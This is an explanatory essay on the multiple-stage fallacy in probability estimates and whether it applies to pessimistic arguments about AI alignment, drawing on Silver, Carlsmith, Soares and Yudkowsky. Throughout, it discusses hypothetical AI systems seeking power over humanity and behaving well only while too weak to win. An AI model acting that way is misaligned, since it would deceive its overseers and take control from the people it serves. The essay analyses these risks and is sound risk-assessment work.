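# Does the multiple-stage fallacy also count against arguments that AI alignment needs many things to go right?

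## What is the multiple-stage fallacy?

The multiple-stage fallacy is a way of arriving at a misleadingly low probability. A forecaster lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a middling chance, multiplies the chances and takes the small result as the probability of the event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, named the fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post about an election forecast. It has since become a familiar objection in debates about how likely AI is to end in catastrophe.

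An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what the people responsible for it intend, and alignment is the problem of building such systems. In an AI catastrophe, AI systems kill nearly all of humanity or permanently take power from it. Some well-known low estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe come from multiplying the probabilities of several stages. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI reply that these estimates are low more because of the method than because of the evidence.

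### Multiplying probabilities

An outcome is conjunctive when it happens only if several things all happen, and disjunctive when any one of several things is enough. Winning a knockout tournament is conjunctive because the winner has to win every match, while being knocked out is disjunctive because one defeat is enough. The opposite of a conjunctive outcome is always disjunctive, and vice versa, because if success requires everything on a list, one missing item is enough for failure.

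The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. The chain rule uses conditional probabilities to give the chance that several things all happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

For a longer list the pattern continues, and each new factor assumes everything before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is a theorem, and nobody in the dispute denies it. Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. P(B|A) equals P(B) only when A and B are independent, so a forecaster can multiply P(A) by P(B) to get the probability of both only in that case.

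Suppose 200 students sit two exams. Half have studied and pass each exam with probability 90%. The other half have not and pass each with probability 10%. On average, 100 students pass each exam (90 who studied and 10 who did not), so each exam has a pass rate of 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives 25% for passing both, but the right answer is 41%, because on average 82 students pass both (81 who studied and 1 who did not). A pass in the first exam is evidence that the student studied, so the conditional probability of passing the second is 82%, and the chain rule gives 0.50 × 0.82 = 0.41. Studying is a common factor, an underlying fact that makes several stages likely to succeed or fail together. This common factor also lowers the chance of passing at least one exam, from the 75% that independence would give to 59%.

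### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article about Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican candidate for president. The explanatory site Arbital, in its page *Multiple stage fallacy*, lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each. Six 50% chances multiplied together come to 1/64, or about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%.

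By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four of six stages, so by Silver's logic he had a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of winning the nomination. Trump, who went on to win it, was at 74% on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability.

Trump's nomination does not by itself show that Silver's forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. Arbital makes a narrower and better criticism. A low forecast in August may have been reasonable, and many people were surprised, but it seems wrong to assume, as the multiplication did, that Trump would still have no better than a 50% chance at each of the last two stages after passing the first four. Correcting that assumption alone raises the August forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%, if the first four stages stay at 50% each and the last two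 together get the markets' 74%. Silver later thought that he should have started at 10 to 12%, a view that Wang (2016) discussed at the time in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Reaching that range also requires raising the first four stages to a little over 60% each.

The comparison with the markets is also slightly unfair to Silver. The March price reflected seven months of news about Trump, much of which nobody could have deduced in August just by supposing he would pass four stages. So 74% is too demanding a standard for Silver's August estimate of the last two stages. Still, 25% looks much too low. If the student example had six exams, each still with a 50% pass rate, multiplying the rates would give the same 1.6%, but the true chance of passing all six would be about 27%. A student who had passed the first four would pass the last two about 81% of the time.

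Silver said that his early numbers, including the six 50% estimates, came from no statistical model but were "subjective odds" turned into percentages, as Morris (2016) reported in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. The modern nomination process goes back only to 1972, and Silver thought the record too thin and patchy to support a formal model. In early January, before Iowa had voted, he was giving Trump a 12 or 13% chance. Trump could have passed at most two of the stages by then, so the original estimates implied about 6%. Silver's new figure was still much too low, but it suggests that when he looked at Trump afresh he did not believe his own 50% estimates for the later stages. After the race he conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

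### The three errors

Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in the usual case of the fallacy. The most important is failing to condition each stage's probability on the success of every earlier stage, as the chain rule requires. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver, when he thought about Trump collecting delegates from March to June, extrapolated from his existing picture of Trump. He should have asked what he would believe about Trump and Republican voters after watching Trump win until March.

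Yudkowsky adds that even people who try to condition on earlier steps succeeding rarely adjust their estimates enough, because imagining a surprise changes the mind much less than experiencing one. His worst example of the fallacy was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of success for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology will revive them. Kaufman had broken that chance into about thirty probabilities. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would both go well. If they did, that would be surprising enough to need an explanation, such as cryonics having become a large and successful business, and in that case someone would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. To estimate the chance properly, Kaufman would have had to look for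 explanations like this at every step. Kaufman replied that all his numbers were conditional, and he doubted that the method deserved to be called a fallacy.

Alternative routes are another source of error. Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the probability of the outcome only if the outcome requires every stage. If the outcome can also happen another way, the product is a lower bound because it leaves out the other routes. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case, but according to Arbital it had some effect, because Trump gathered so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place. One could equally call that a failure to condition, since a candidate who arrives at the convention with a majority of the delegates has very nearly won it.

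The remaining error is that people tend to give uncertain events probabilities near the middle of the scale, which makes any event look improbable once it is split into enough stages. Ten stages at 70% each multiply to under 3%, and even ten at 90% come to 35%. By the chain rule, splitting a stage should leave the total unchanged, so the more pieces there are, the higher the probability of each must be. A single stage at 50% becomes two stages at about 71%, or four at about 84%. A forecaster who splits that stage into four and gives each piece 50% has lowered the estimate from a half to a sixteenth without learning anything. Yudkowsky warns that a motivated sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

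He thinks people who have read about overconfidence are most at risk. The markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages implied roughly 90% for gathering enough delegates and then 80% for the convention. Without a market to point to, a forecaster who wrote down "90%" would have heard that things people call 90% likely happen much less often than that. Readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together likelier than one of them alone, are also easily misled. They have learned that every added condition lowers the probability, so a long list of conditions looks to them like good practice. Yudkowsky first called the multiple-stage fallacy the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy".

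### Carlsmith's six premises

In AI debates, the best-known estimate accused of the multiple-stage fallacy comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Carlsmith focuses on AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. He sets out six premises and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

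| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems, once in use, seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
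| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. His comments on the separate figures show that he tries to condition each premise on the earlier ones. He writes that the probability of the fourth premise "goes up a lot" once one assumes the second and third, since they describe a world in which builders already find dangerous systems tempting. He keeps it at 65% because he expects smaller accidents to give warning first, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid losses in the trillions. He grants that a world in which the first four premises hold is in a dire state, but he gives the fifth 40% because damage worth about six Hurricane Katrinas is far short of the loss of all human power. Someone pressing Yudkowsky's charge would scrutinize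 that 40%, because in such a world the warnings have already come and the responses to them have fallen short.

Carlsmith knew of the charge when he wrote, and he cites both Yudkowsky's post and Kaufman's reply in a footnote. He grants that it may be hard to imagine fully what the earlier premises would imply, which would make the premises look less connected than they are. The total may also depend too much on the number of premises, if people are reluctant to give any of them a very high probability. And the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false, so he concedes that his figure is a lower bound. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power without having all three of the properties he describes. He guesses that scenarios outside the list would add a percentage point or two.

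But Carlsmith also warned that the opposite practice, squeezing the argument into one or two premises or simply guessing the final answer, can hide how many things the conclusion depends on. As a partial check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also recast it as an argument that the catastrophe will be avoided, which gives about 95%. These agreements are weak evidence, because he had set out to make his numbers consistent and was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, as he says himself.

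He asked readers to put very little weight on the numbers. Using low and high guesses for each premise gave him answers from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The whole story also seemed to him very specific, and such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong. He was also concerned that his friends and colleagues were people who had chosen to worry about this risk.

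In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to over 10%. Small increases in several premises can double a product like his. Raising the first five by six to twelve points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, brings the total above 10%. By November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he was putting the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, this time without giving a date. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI called the original 5% "much too low".

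### The same charge in the other direction

The dispute is still going. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose thesis is its title, with "it" standing for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog replied with a review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. The review names five things that could prevent the catastrophe and gives each a chance of doing so, assuming the others have not:

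- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training turns out to align them (70%).
- Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training failed (70%).
- A near-disaster frightens people into shutting the systems down (60%).
- The AI proves unable to defeat humanity (20%).

For a catastrophe all five have to fail, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he hadn't committed it because every number was explicitly conditional. He said Silver's case was different because if Trump got through the early stages, he was very likely to get through them all, whereas a misaligned AI still might not kill everyone even if no warning disasters had come first.

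Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused the blogger of all three errors. Calling a probability conditional does not ensure that one has imagined the condition properly. Harms also thought the list left out several ways AI could lead to disaster, including a single rogue system in a world of well-behaved ones and a gradual loss of human control through competition. He named deliberate misuse too, which the blogger had partly addressed by separately estimating a probability of about 8% for other ways AI could end in extinction or lasting disempowerment.

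Harms objected most strongly to the blogger's appeal to "the outside view on each step", meaning a general-purpose guess that ignores the details of the case. He illustrated the problem with a made-up calculation. To survive superintelligent AI for a hundred years, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on. A forecaster who knows nothing particular about, say, 2093 might think 99% a sensible figure for that year. Using 99% for every year gives a 37% chance of surviving the century and a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Harms meant this result to be absurd, and the exam example helps to show why it is. A civilisation that has lived safely alongside superintelligent machines for sixty-seven years has very probably learned how to do it, so its chance of surviving the next year should be much better than the general-purpose guess.

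In this calculation, however, the small number at the end is the chance of survival. Pessimists about AI seriously make arguments of this form. They say that survival needs many things to go right, that each of them is doubtful, and that survival is therefore unlikely. This is a conjunctive success argument, and it has the features Yudkowsky warned about in Silver's forecast: a list, a doubtful chance for each item, and a small product. If the multiple-stage fallacy counts against Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe, does it also count against a pessimist's 5% chance of survival?

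## How do pessimists argue that survival needs many things to go right?

The clearest example of an argument that survival needs many things to go right is Nate Soares's July 2022 forum post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Soares uses "ruin" to mean the catastrophe that follows if such AI is misaligned, and he put its chance at more than 90% "in our lifetimes".

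Soares thinks that most possible outcomes are ruin and that survival is the narrow target. He wrote the post because people kept misreading him. They thought he believed catastrophe would take an unlikely series of events, and they could not see why he was so confident it would happen. Others took him to mean that ruin is unlikely but bad enough to worry about anyway, which he also rejected.

### Soares's list

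In the survival scenario Soares describes, a leading organisation builds AGI, aligns it, and uses it to prevent the world's destruction, presumably by somebody else's misaligned system. He sorts the conditions this would require into three lists and says that none of them is complete.

The first group of conditions concerns the state of the world. There has to be a way of using early AGI that would prevent disaster, and it has to work with systems no more capable than people can realistically align at that stage. At least one leading organisation has to know of this strategy, accept it, and have enough time to build AGI, align it and use it. Soares thinks having enough time very likely means that either one organisation is several years ahead of everyone else, or all the organisations able to build AGI are cautious, friendly and careful not to put pressure on one another. Governments and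 other authorities must also not get in the way by acting erratically.

The next conditions concern solving the technical problem of alignment. Alignment researchers must have a central role in developing the AGI. They must work productively and see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Either many people must be able to work on the problems in parallel, without a long sequence of steps, or the researchers need a lot of time. Much of the work must also happen before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying misaligned AGI until the research is finished.

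The last group of requirements is about how the leading organisations behave. The teams that first get AGI have to care about alignment in the right way. Soares's example of the wrong way is a team that wants to raise its AGI with kindness and believes that any attempt to give it human values will make it hate us. The organisation's bureaucracy has to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, quite possibly under great time pressure and while experts disagree. People inside have to notice warning signs, and they might need a lot of influence there for this to help. The team must not leak the technology or spread it by splitting up. It must not leak its earlier insights either, because the size of its lead may decide whether it has three years or six months to work out alignment.

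That makes about fifteen main conditions, but some cover much more than others, so their number is a poor guide to how hard survival is. Seeing every lethal problem in time is almost the whole task of alignment research, while keeping insights private matters only because it protects the lead.

Soares leaves out the deliberate misuse of AI because he would be fairly optimistic about people who had cleared all these hurdles. His list also applies only if humanity has to face the alignment problem at all. Humanity might avoid it, for instance by running a faithful copy of a human brain on a computer before anyone builds AGI. Soares says the chance of avoiding the problem sets a minimum for the chance of survival, but he is pessimistic enough about the ways he knows of that he still puts the overall chance of catastrophe above 90%.

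### Conjunctive survival and disjunctive ruin

Soares calls ruin disjunctive in his title, and his list makes survival conjunctive. These are the same claim. Let W, T and O stand for the conditions on the world, on technical alignment and on the organisations. If survival requires all three groups, and failing any of them means ruin, then:

survival = W and T and O

ruin = (not W) or (not T) or (not O)

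P(ruin) = 1 − P(W) × P(T|W) × P(O|W and T)

If each of the three factors were 50%, the chance of survival would be 12.5% and the chance of ruin 87.5%. If each were slightly lower, at about 46%, the chance of ruin would be 90%. So someone can be very pessimistic overall without assigning an extreme probability to any one factor, as in Silver's forecast.

The algebra does not establish how likely ruin is, and calling ruin disjunctive adds no evidence. The argument's substance is the claim that each condition is necessary for survival. Soares weakens that claim a little by saying that some conditions trade off against each other, so a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team.

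The commenter titotal pointed out under Soares's post that the argument also has an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity with a probability near 100%. Titotal added that an AI could do things nobody wanted without causing human extinction. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had helped edit the post, expected the AI to win, arguing that evolution never selected human brains for science and that the average person cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. He also noted that the Go program AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger granted that Go does not prove the same about science that depends on physical data, which a program cannot generate by playing against itself, but he thought it a strong hint.

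Ruin also needs a few things to happen: someone has to build AGI, it has to be misaligned, and it has to defeat humanity. Carlsmith stated premises like these explicitly and gave several of them middling probabilities, whereas Soares expects them to come true unless people prevent it. Much of their disagreement is about whether survival or ruin is the outcome that needs explaining.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) includes Jack Rabuck's description of a disagreement he heard in Dwarkesh Patel's four-hour podcast interview of Yudkowsky. Rabuck thought Patel saw the end of humanity as a chain with many links, where breaking any link would save us, while Yudkowsky saw humanity's survival as the chain. Each therefore thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. MIRI applies the same contrast to whether AI would stay at the human level long enough for society to adapt.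 It argues that AI as good at science as people are should soon become much better, because any one of its speed, its mathematical ability or its capacity to run on more hardware could be enough. AI would stay at the human level only if none of these advantages took effect.

### The first critical try

A second version of the argument is about the first critical try, the first time an AI system is powerful enough that nobody could correct a failure of alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky listed problems that he thought humanity was not on course to solve by then. He thought ordinary science could solve them given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

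He illustrates this with the history of neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. For decades most of them used a function called the sigmoid, which squeezes each signal into a fixed range. The ReLU, a simpler function that leaves positive signals alone and turns negative ones into zero, came into common use only much later. A textbook from the future may contain equally simple and robust methods for alignment, but people will have to make the first critical try without it.

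Yudkowsky calls the periods on either side of that moment Before and After. In a comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he wrote that in the first period "you can observe your failures and learn from them", while in the second "failure kills the observer". He added that moving gradually from Before to After does not help, because the lessons of the first period still have to hold in the second.

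Pessimists argue that developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. Stronger systems will differ from those in many ways at once, and some of the methods will probably fail as a result. A fatal failure leaves no second attempt, so the methods have to keep working despite all the differences on the first critical try.

Suppose 24 things change. The developers foresee and prepare for 18 of them but know nothing about the other six, and they have never tested their fixes under the real conditions. If each change independently had a 95% chance of doing no fatal harm, the chance of getting through all 24 would be about 29%. For a 90% chance overall, developers would need about a 99.6% chance on each one. These numbers make the task look hopeless, but they depend on treating the changes as independent and on the arbitrary choice of 24.

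Yudkowsky argues mainly from engineering history in his fullest recent statement, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), which contains no calculation of this kind. One of his cases is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines during eleven months without gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown probes before, but no test on the ground could reproduce those eleven months.

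Yudkowsky expects a much larger change with superintelligence. A weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it cannot overpower humanity, so its good behaviour may only reflect that conclusion. A stronger one will conclude that it can. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to test whether to trust them with a billion. They may return the ten because it is not worth stealing. The length of the list matters much less here than in the two-dozen version, because one change that no safe test can reproduce would be enough to make the tests unreliable.

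Yudkowsky claims that earlier experience helps but will not be enough. He says the Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without it. He thinks experience will fall short because in a poorly understood field "the first dozen ideas prove to fail under load".

His space examples are less discouraging than he makes them sound. Viking 1, another of his cases, worked on the surface of Mars for six years before engineers sent it a battery update that overwrote its antenna-pointing software and permanently ended contact. He also says that space probes succeed more often than not. So careful engineers can often get a one-shot project right, and his pessimism depends mainly on the further claim that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space, which may well be true but can't be shown from the history of space flight.

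The AI safety researcher Sam Marks, replying under Yudkowsky's essay, agreed that there will be critical tries. He thinks each new level of AI capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, until people hand over to AI systems that can manage the situation from then on. On this view too, survival needs many things to go right, since humanity has to get through every level. But Marks thinks that work with weaker systems at one level can substantially reduce the danger at the next, by improving alignment methods, protecting the world against attack and getting useful research out of the weaker AIs themselves. He saw the dispute as being about how much such work helps, and said that the essay had not changed his mind on that. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky thinks one relevant change is probably enough to be fatal, while the optimists either expect fewer such changes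 or think it would take more of them to be fatal.

### What the lists are for

Writers can use a list of conditions to calculate a probability, as Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog did, or to give a general impression of how hard something is. They can also use the items as headings for separate arguments, each of which has to stand on its own.

Soares uses his list of about fifteen conditions to give an impression. He calls it a toy model and doesn't assign probabilities to the conditions or multiply them. He says the chance of survival is greater than the product of the chances of meeting each challenge, because they all depend partly on humanity's general competence. If he had given each condition a 50% chance and multiplied, he would have got about one chance in 33,000. At 80% each, he would have got 3.5%.

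He attributes most of the remaining chance of survival to the possibility that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be, or that his whole model is badly mistaken. He leaves only a "teeny chance" that humanity gets past all the obstacles as he describes them. The 90% is thus mostly a judgement about competence. This avoids the mistake of multiplying probabilities as if they were independent, but it also makes his figure hard to check. A reader who is more hopeful about institutions, or about some of the items, cannot use the list to work out their own figure.

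Pessimists and their critics also disagree about how much to allow for being wrong. In an exchange that MIRI reprints, Aryeh Englander asked Yudkowsky why doubts about his own model did not lower his estimate of the risk, given that most rival models imply less danger. Yudkowsky answered that "you can't milk success out of uncertainty": someone unsure how rockets work should not become more confident that a rocket will land on target. This holds for uncertainty about details, since most wrong ways of building a rocket fail. But Englander was asking about the chance that the rocket is the wrong comparison. If a forecaster gives 20% to a view on which survival is 80% likely, the overall chance of survival is at least 16%, whatever the other views imply. Yudkowsky can keep his estimate of survival very low only by giving the optimistic views very little weight. He does so because, he says, hard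 problems always attract optimists who have not seen the difficulty, so he learns little from their existence.

The ten points in MIRI's essay are much closer to separate arguments. They include reasons to expect AI to overtake human scientists quickly, reasons to think that plans for very ambitious goals are dangerous whoever or whatever makes them, and a general pessimism about new safety-critical software, which usually goes wrong in ways its makers did not expect. Each has its own grounds, so a reader can reject one and keep the others. According to a footnote, the claims do not all have to be true for a catastrophe to be likely. Some matter more than others, though. The writer would be "outright optimistic" on learning that AGI was 200 years away, so the essay's pessimism depends heavily on the claim that AGI could be near.

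The essay also warns against reading too much into the form of the argument. Rocket launches need many things to go right at once, yet NASA has a high success rate. If a thousand independent parts each work 99.99% of the time, they will all work about 90% of the time. MIRI therefore does not treat the fact that any one of many failures could lead to ruin as conclusive evidence that ruin is highly probable. In its view, this fact shows how someone could rationally reach a high probability, given enough evidence about the particular obstacles.

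The pessimists' more recent public case depends still less on a long list. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Soares and Yudkowsky, argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to have the wrong ones, and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. It concludes that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Like Carlsmith's premises, these are steps towards ruin, but *The Problem* doesn't give them numerical probabilities. It calls two of them "very likely" and doesn't estimate how likely they all are together.

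Soares, Yudkowsky and their MIRI colleagues do not derive a small chance of survival by multiplying probabilities in any of these pieces. *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, which responds to the philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of the book, comes closest to a calculation. It argues that nobody could easily be more than 90% confident in a whole conjunction of claims, and that racing to build superintelligence therefore carries at least a double-digit risk of ruin. Because the 90% applies to the conjunction as a whole, splitting the claims more finely cannot lower it. MacAskill replied that a 10% chance of ruin was neither what the book argued for nor what he had been arguing against. His objection is fair, because doubt about whether every condition will hold is enough to support a 10% risk, but a risk above 90% requires positive reasons to think that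 at least one of them will fail.

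## Does the charge apply to those arguments in the same way?

As far as the arithmetic goes, the charge applies in the same way. The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen, whether they lead to catastrophe or survival. A forecaster who understates the probability of each step will also understate the probability of the outcome, so the forecast will be too hopeful if the steps lead to AI taking power and too gloomy if they lead to human survival.

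The original charge is also not limited to one side. Arbital defines the fallacy for any "final outcome" and warns that a determined person can make almost any proposition look improbable this way, including things that actually happen. Yudkowsky, whom the page quotes, says he has never used this style of reasoning and calls it "a doomed methodology". By that standard, a pessimist should not multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival either.

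Suppose survival requires six conditions, and each really has a 90% chance given the earlier ones. The chance of survival is then 0.9^6, or about 53%. A cautious forecaster who finds 90% hard to defend and estimates 80% for each condition gets 26%, which raises the estimated chance of catastrophe from 47% to 74%. If the six conditions were instead steps that a catastrophe required, the same caution would lower the estimated chance of catastrophe from 53% to 26%.

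Shading estimates toward 50% can also raise their product, because it raises any probability that is really below 50%. If three conditions for survival had true chances of 10%, 90% and 90%, the chance of survival would be about 8%. Someone who shaded them to 30%, 80% and 80% would overestimate it at about 19%.

The habit of giving middling answers pulls a product towards what 50% for every condition would give, which is 12.5% for three conditions and about 1.6% for six. It makes a forecast too low only if the true figure is higher than that. Soares puts survival below 10%, so even 50% for each of his three groups of conditions would make him more hopeful than he is. Middling answers to each of his fifteen or so conditions could explain his pessimism, but he did not multiply them.

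### Soares's argument against Carlsmith

Soares set out the general argument in his 2021 *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If a forecaster breaks an event into n steps that must all happen, and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each, the answer will drift towards 1 in 2^n. Six steps give 1 in 64 (1.6%) and three give 1 in 8 (12.5%). Carlsmith's six-premise and three-premise versions both came out at about 5%, close to the geometric mean of those two values (4.4%). Soares was worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

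The match with the geometric mean is weak evidence for the charge. Carlsmith's six probabilities range from 40% to 95%, and the last probability in his three-premise version is only 20%. Someone hedging on three premises would give each about 50% and get roughly 12.5% overall, but Carlsmith's estimate is well below that. However, he deliberately made the two versions agree, so the shorter one doesn't show that he avoided the fallacy either.

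Soares also tried the exercise on himself. On the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Then he went through the six premises off the cuff and gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Answering twice as many questions had lowered his estimate by eight points, although he had learned nothing about AI in between. He had guessed beforehand that this would happen, and he took it as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the effect. These are one person's quick guesses, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

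He was least impressed by Carlsmith's restatement of the argument in positive terms, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Survival is disjunctive in that version, because humanity is safe if any one of the premises fails. Giving each of n premises a probability near 50% pushes the chance that at least one fails towards (2^n − 1)/2^n, which is 63/64 for six premises and 7/8 for three. The 95% is the original 5% subtracted from 100%, so it has the same error, if there is one.

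Carlsmith answered that he meant the positive wording to address a different problem, which is that some people think scepticism is a virtue and so give a low probability to any claim they are shown. Rewording a claim as its opposite is a sensible guard against this, because the sceptic's low numbers then push the estimate the other way, but it doesn't change the number of stages.

The effect of the choice of list is easiest to see with a forecaster who has no opinion at all and answers 50% to every question:

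| What the list contains | Chance of catastrophe with three items | Chance of catastrophe with six items |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that catastrophe requires | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Conditions that survival requires | 87.5% | 98.4% |

Soares complained that the final probability in Carlsmith's report might depend mostly on "which side gets the conjunctions". Readers could make the same complaint about a pessimist's list of things that must go right.

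People who worry about AI sometimes treat destruction, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires several things to happen. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers or a ban could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Failing that, extremely powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Any one of these is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand.

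Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Their format tends to turn middling answers into a low risk, so middling answers can't explain the size of their estimate. They also show what an optimist would have to believe. If the two ways of never getting extremely powerful AI have a combined chance of at most 80%, then keeping the risk under 5% requires at least a 75% chance that good goals or good oversight will save us. This is a better use of a list than just assigning a probability to each item, because it shows the reader how high the numbers must be to support a hopeful conclusion.

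### Setting the two accounts side by side

Soares made up a conjunctive argument for survival to show what one feels like. In it, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent about it. Someone trying to be "virtuously uncertain" might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these are not his own numbers.

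His remedy, which follows from the example, is for a forecaster to write down conjunctive accounts of both catastrophe and survival, and then reconcile them. Carlsmith found this framing helpful. Shortening the list or turning it into its disjunctive opposite is not enough.

A reader who finds both lists reasonable might accept both Carlsmith's 5% and the example's 22.5% as estimates. These add up to only 27.5%, although the two outcomes cover nearly everything that can happen. Some other disaster could end humanity before 2070, but it could hardly account for the missing 72.5%, so at least one estimate must be too low.

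Estimates of the chance of disaster and the chance of safety can both be too low if forecasters list the right conditions but combine them wrongly. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models are both simplifications. Suppose a disaster happens if C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is true, and the three are independent, with chances of 50%, 50% and 20%. The chance of disaster is then 40%. A forecaster who thinks disaster requires all three would put it at 5%. A forecaster who thinks safety requires avoiding all three would put the chance of safety at 20%, when it is really 60%.

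The sum of 27.5% does not show where the error lies. Scaling both figures up to total 100% would give 18% for catastrophe and 82% for survival, but that assumes both are too low by the same factor, and there is no reason to think so. Comparing the lists item by item is more informative.

Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that it would not be possible and affordable to build the dangerous kind of system by 2070. In that case, humanity reaches 2070 without having faced the problem, however hard alignment is and however careless the researchers are. Anyone who accepts the 35% must therefore put survival above 22.5%. The survival list was wrong to require easy alignment and a good research culture even in futures where no such system can be built yet.

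The example gives 50% to having at least 20 years, and Carlsmith's 35% is part of that, since 2070 was nearly 50 years away when Soares wrote. This leaves 15% for futures in which dangerous systems arrive before 2070 but after more than 20 years of preparation. In those futures, the chance of survival is 45% (the other two conditions, 75% × 60%), which adds about 7 points to the 35%. The corrected chance of survival is about 42%.

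That still leaves about 53% unassigned. The disputed futures are those where dangerous systems arrive by 2070 but something on the survival list is missing, because there was too little time, alignment was hard, or the research culture was poor. Together they have a probability of about 58%. On the survival list, all of them end in catastrophe. Carlsmith's 5% implies that humanity avoids catastrophe in more than nine in ten of them. A reader who thinks humanity would avoid it in half of them should put catastrophe at about 29%, a figure that neither list gives.

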